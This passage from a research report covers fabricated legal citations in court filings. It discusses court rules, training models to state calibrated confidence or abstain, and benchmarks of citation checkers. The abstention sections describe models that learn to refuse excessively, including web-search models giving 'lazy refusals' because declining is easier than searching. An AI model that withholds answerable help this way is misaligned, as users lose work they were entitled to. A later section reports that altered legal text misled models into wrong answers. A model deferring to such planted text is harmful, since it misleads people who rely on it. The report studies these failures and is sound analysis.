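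On 28 May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court made the duty to check explicit by amending the state's rule on signing court documents (*Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, SC2026-0673). The signer must now represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The amendment took effect on 15 June and applies to self-represented people as well as lawyers, according to the National Law Review. The ABA Journal reports that courts may punish violations with sanctions including a reprimand, an order to pay legal fees and dismissal of the case.

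The rule replaced local orders requiring people to disclose or certify their use of AI. It applies to any false citation, whatever produced it, which avoids the problem in *State v. Smith*. The Nebraska court could remove the fake cases and refer the lawyer for discipline without deciding whether AI had invented them. Sobel and colleagues favour this approach because a hallucinated citation and a human error can look identical.

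Some lawyers find the promise redundant. A commentary in NY Daily Record (2026) asked whether it shouldn't "go without saying". The duty already existed, at least for lawyers, and Judge Castel needed no AI rule to punish the lawyers in *Mata*. The Florida rule may matter more to self-represented people, who may not know they have to look up the cases a chatbot gives them. According to Demir, Texas has proposed a more detailed promise that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Neither the Florida rule nor the Texas proposal, as Demir describes it, mentions whether the authority is still good law.

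### Whether the penalties deter

The number of decisions can't answer this question alone, because it depends on four things:

decisions = filings written with AI × share with an error the filer misses × share of those errors that someone catches × share of those that a court writes about

Suppose people file 10,000 documents written with AI, 4 percent contain an error, someone catches half of the errors, and courts mention half of the caught errors in decisions, one per decision. That makes 100 decisions. If the number of documents then doubles, there are still 100 decisions if the error rate halves, though filers have become much more careful. There are also 100 if the error rate stays the same and only a quarter of errors are caught, which would be much worse.

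AI use is rising. A survey cited by Hicks found that 96 percent of law students in summer jobs at firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026 (KQED, *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*). Detection has probably improved too, because courts and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and can use checking software.

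Yet the number of new cases seems to have fallen during 2026. Robert cites Charlotin's figures of 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Because AI use has grown and detection has improved, a real fall would mean that fewer errors are reaching the courts, unless judges have stopped writing about them.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, however, because decisions enter the database late. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 decisions for the years before 2026. Around the end of 2025, the database contained only 712. The difference is about a third of 712 and presumably consists mostly of older decisions that Charlotin found later. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by a third, it would reach about 500 and exceed the first quarter's. That much growth is less likely for a quarter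 that had already been over for almost two months, but it is too early to be confident about the trend.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, not the courts. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that newer ChatGPT models did not consistently invent fewer citations, which is some evidence against this explanation. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent of its citations, and newer models cited more cases per document, which leaves more to check. But GPT-5.1 came out in 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models people used in the second half of 2026.

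Lawyers' share of the cases stayed at about 40 percent between October 2025 and October 2026. If professional discipline were a strong deterrent, that share might have fallen, because self-represented people have no licence to lose. This is only weak evidence against a strong deterrent effect, since lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster than other people's, and courts can also fine people who represent themselves.

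Deterrence also requires people to know about the risk. Three years after *Mata*, the lawyer in the New Mexico appeal said he had not understood how far AI could invent facts. A justice told him that the problem was "an above-the-fold story every single day". Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one whom courts criticized in four cases within 30 days. He may have filed some of those documents before the first reprimand, so they don't prove that he ignored it.

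The Florida rule allows a better test. Researchers could compare the share of citations to nonexistent cases in Florida filings before and after 15 June 2026 with the share in a state that made no such change. Counting errors in filings would avoid the delays and gaps in published decisions, and most of the improvement in AI models should affect both states equally.

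## Training models to abstain and checking their citations by machine

People often don't check AI text even when a court rule requires it, so developers have tried to reduce how much checking readers have to do. They can train a model to state a confidence level and to decline to answer when that level is too low. They can also use software to compare the finished text with its sources.

### Rewarding honest confidence

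Developers usually train reasoning models with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and changed the reward to

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap is known as the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published it in a weather journal in 1950.

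Suppose an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. If the model outputs a confidence of 95 percent, its reward is 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 when the answer is right and −0.95² = −0.9025 when it is wrong. The average is 0.6 × 0.9975 − 0.4 × 0.9025, or about 0.24. If the model outputs 60 percent, the reward is 0.84 or −0.36, and the average is 0.36.

If a model has a chance p of being right and states a confidence q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². The subtracted term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

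If a model were rewarded only for calibration, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding a point for correctness removes this incentive, but only if the penalty for a bad confidence estimate has a limit. A logarithmic penalty has no limit. Under it, an answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct would earn about −0.07 on average even if the model stated its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

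Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Measure | Ordinary reward | Reward with confidence |
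|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six unfamiliar tests | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six unfamiliar tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward produced an error of 0.37, the same as that of a model that claimed 100 percent confidence in everything and was right 63 percent of the time. The new reward nearly eliminated the error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average.

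The model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, its confidence was higher for the right one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent after ordinary training. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

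This kind of training might not improve the tenancy answer. It rewards answers that match the answer key, and a key from 2024 contains the old rule, so the model would learn to be confident about a rule that was about to expire.

### What abstaining costs

Even when a model's confidence is well calibrated, someone has to decide when an answer is too doubtful to give. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) builds that decision into training, using the same kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ). The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help, a threshold of 50 percent, and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, a threshold of about 99 percent.

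An invented example shows the drawback of abstaining. A perfectly calibrated model gets 100 questions. It has a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60 percent on each of another 40, and 20 percent on each of the last 20.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Answer above 50% (λ = 1) | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Answer above 75% (λ = 3) | 36 | 4 | 60 |

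The 50 percent threshold is a good trade-off, since it avoids 16 errors and loses only 4 right answers. Raising it to 75 percent avoids another 16 errors but loses 24 more right answers. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but most people would stop using a search engine that left 60 of 100 questions unanswered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found with several models and datasets that developers can directly control this trade-off by changing the size of the reward for abstaining.

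Training can also make a model abstain too often. Early in training, a model may be right only 30 percent of the time. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, answering earns −0.4 on average, so the model learns to abstain. According to *KARL* (2026), this can become permanent. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones, but if every attempt is "I don't know", they all earn the same score and the model stops learning.

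Models that search the web may also give up because declining is much easier than a search with several steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". To reduce it, the paper adjusts the reward for refusing from question to question, and cuts that reward when the model refuses more often than expected.

Laboratories now report on abstention in system cards, the documents about testing that they publish with new models. Anthropic writes in its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right minus wrong) is slightly lower, so the extra answers must have been wrong about as often as they were right. The change is therefore bad for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one.

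*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 60.1 percent of a set of difficult questions right and was unsure about 12.9 percent, which leaves 27 percent wrong. When the model didn't get a question right, it therefore gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The summary also describes 60.1 percent as "nearly doubling" Claude Opus 4.6's 41 percent, but the increase is just under half.

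### Checking a text step by step

Abstention can't remove errors that a model states with high confidence, so somebody still has to check the text. The following table shows a typical automated check of the tenancy answer.

| Step | Applied to the tenancy answer | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | "A tenant must object in writing" is one claim, with section 574b(1) as its source | None directly, but a claim that gets lost here goes unchecked |
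| Find each source | Search a collection of statutes for section 574b | None directly, though a failed search is a warning |
| Confirm that the source exists | It does | Fabricated citation |
| Compare the claim with the passage | The 2024 text requires writing, so the claim passes | Misrepresented citation, stretched figure |
| Confirm that the source is current | The wording changed on 1 January 2025, so the claim fails | Outdated source |

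The comparison would already catch the error if the software fetched today's Code, but with an old commentary only the last step would.

A checker that searches only for the number would miss a stretched figure, since "73" does appear in the survey of Bavarian lawyers. The checker also has to compare what the number measures in the survey with how the generated text uses it.

The software also has to track which claims depend on others. The statement that V could reject the email has no citation of its own and depends on the claim about written form. Once that claim fails the check, the software should no longer mark the conclusion as supported.

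### How well software finds bad citations

The benchmark in *Who Checks the Citations?* measures the middle steps. It uses 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into half of them by inventing references, giving cases the wrong names, changing page numbers and replacing a word or two in quotations with synonyms.

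To alter holdings, a language model, Qwen3-32B, copied out the sentence that a citation supported and rewrote it to misrepresent the case. The instructions listed seven methods, such as switching which side has to prove something, turning a duty into an option, or moving a rule to the wrong stage of a trial. The new sentence had to sound plausible and fit the surrounding text. One brief, for example, argued that parole commissioners could be sued when they acted under a particular statute on the District of Columbia. The model replaced the statute with the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

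A senior legal expert reviewed 40 of these labels and agreed with 95 percent of them. The researchers also added 300 holdings that language models had attributed to real cases, of which 258 were wrong.

The checking models could search the web, and could look up cases and read the opinions in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. The table shows how many of the errors they found.

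| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 94% | 100% | 58% |
| Name and reference from different cases | 100% | 84% | 100% | 49% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% | 19% | 19% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% | 31% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83% | 66% | 60% | 46% |
| **All errors** | 84% | 63% | 67% | 41% |
| **Share of flags that were correct** | 41% | 76% | 17% | 12% |

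Software can therefore catch nearly all invented cases, but it is less reliable on misrepresented holdings, the errors most likely to change the outcome of a case. GPT-5 still found five in six of them, and a tired lawyer might not find more.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Of the passages that GPT-5 flagged, 59 percent contained no error. That share would be higher in real filings, where errors are rarer than in the benchmark, which has an error in about a quarter of its citations. If only 6 in 100 citations were defective, as Sobel and colleagues found, and GPT-5 raised false alarms at the same rate, a rough calculation suggests that only about one flag in eight would be correct. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

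Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 real citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini flagged 87 as errors, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. The better checkers looked elsewhere before deciding. GPT-5 confirmed one unpublished South Carolina decision by finding a later court document that quoted it. This approach is sensible, but it could also confirm an invented case once other filings have repeated it.

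Page numbers were also hard to check because many are available only in Westlaw and Lexis. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, which puts people without a lawyer at a disadvantage. Canada has a free national database, and one tribunal there wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5 percent of them, and the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. But the checkers already found mistakes that human authors had missed, including *Plyler v. Doe* misspelled as *Plyer v. Doe*.

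None of the five error types covers overruled precedents, and CourtListener doesn't record whether a decision is still good law. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the last step of the check.

### Checking whether a source is current

Shah and colleagues tested that step with technical standards for the internet. The organisation that publishes them keeps an exact record of which standard replaced which, so the right answers needed no expert judgement. For each of 48 replaced standards, the researchers wrote an answer that cited it after its replacement had appeared. The four language models that judged the answers were given the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new standard, but not the sentences that announced the replacement.

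When the judges also had the correct record, three of them caught all 48 errors and the fourth caught 47. A simple lookup in the record also catches all 48 without a language model, so these scores are little evidence of skill. Shah and colleagues therefore deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

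| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Plain lookup | | 0 | |

The incomplete record made every judge worse than no record at all. The judges passed nearly all the answers they missed without comment, although the newer standard was in the prompt. The record's wording explains little of this. When it read "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini still caught only 6 errors and GPT-5.5 only 10.

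When warned that the record might omit replacements, three judges again caught most of the errors that the record had led them to miss, but they also raised false alarms again. Some standards in the test had a newer companion that updated them without replacing them. Of 48 answers citing such standards, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 without the record, none with it, and 8 when the warning was added. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, instead of weighing one against the other.

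Trusting an official-looking record is defensible when nothing suggests that it has gaps, but the judges failed to report the conflict between the record and the evidence. When Shah and colleagues added "record and evidence disagree" as a possible finding, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, while no other judge used it more than three times.

Without the record, the judges may also have relied on how similar the two documents looked. Gemma caught 29 of 33 errors when the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, but only 2 of 15 when the titles differed. This could be a problem in law, where, for example, the act that changed the tenancy rule looks nothing like the Civil Code. The test also covers only cases where one document entirely replaced another, whereas the tenancy amendment changed one phrase.

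High catch rates can also mislead. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of 48 correct citations of the same standards, dated before the standards were replaced. It was flagging old documents without comparing the dates.

### Legal text that misleads the checker

A checker also depends on the passages it receives. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered from memory, then with the text of both acts, and then with altered versions. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between the acts to suggest a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

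The last column shows the same test on medical exam questions. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25 percent right.

| Model | Law, from memory | Law, true text | Law, altered text | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
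| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

The true text helped every model a lot, and the altered text pushed nearly all of them below chance. Gemini answered 70.5 percent of the questions correctly from memory but only 14 percent with the altered text, so on more than half of all the questions, it was right from memory and wrong with the altered text. Even a small amount of false text could mislead a model. GPT-OSS 20B got about 36 percent of the legal questions right with only a fifth of the passages altered.

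Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority, and that law is more vulnerable than medicine. Their table doesn't fully support either claim. The three strongest models had the lowest scores with altered legal text, but Qwen-3 8B resisted slightly better than the smaller Qwen model. Four of the seven models did worse with altered medical text than with altered legal text.

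How much of this is a fault is also debatable. A model often cannot detect a forged date in an official-looking regulation, and a model that ignored the documents would be useless for checking. The result is a good reason to control where the documents come from, but it is weaker evidence about how models handle ordinary outdated text, because the alterations were designed to mislead.

### Checkers that share the writer's weaknesses

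A second model is an attractive checker because it is cheap to run and can read anything, but its usefulness depends on how likely it is to catch the first model's errors.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the checker misses 20 percent of the errors, so it approves 20 wrong answers. If the checker learned the same outdated rules as the model from the same kind of training data, it might miss 80 percent of the errors and approve 80 wrong answers. Testing the checker on random errors wouldn't reveal this, since it might do well on everything except the mistakes that both models make.

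A second model with a training cutoff in 2024 would probably also treat a handwritten signature as required when checking the tenancy answer. Given the same old commentary from the same search, it would find the claim in the passage and approve it. The two models' agreement would then count as only one source of evidence. Shah and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models used as judges favoured their own output, and citation judges accepted claims that the passage didn't justify.

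A different model may help, especially one with a later cutoff or its own search, but an independent record helps in a way that another model can't because its errors come from a different source. A database of statutes with dates can settle whether a version was in force on 20 February 2025 by comparing two dates, and the result doesn't depend on how often the old rule appears in training data or how convincing the answer sounds. Citators do a similar job for American case law.

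Records also have gaps, as the experiment with the standards shows, so it may be better to run the lookup and the model's check separately than to give the record to the model. In that experiment, a lookup in the incomplete record would have caught 24 of the 48 errors, and Gemini caught 23 of the other 24 from the documents alone. A person reviewing everything that either check flagged would have seen 47 of the errors, along with six false alarms among the 48 standards that a newer one had only updated. When Gemini did the whole job with the incomplete record in the prompt, it caught 25 of the errors.

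Nobody has tested this arrangement on legal texts, where the database would have to be more detailed. A list of statutes in force would not have exposed the error in the tenancy answer, because the German Civil Code is still in force. The database would need a date for each version of section 574b to catch it.
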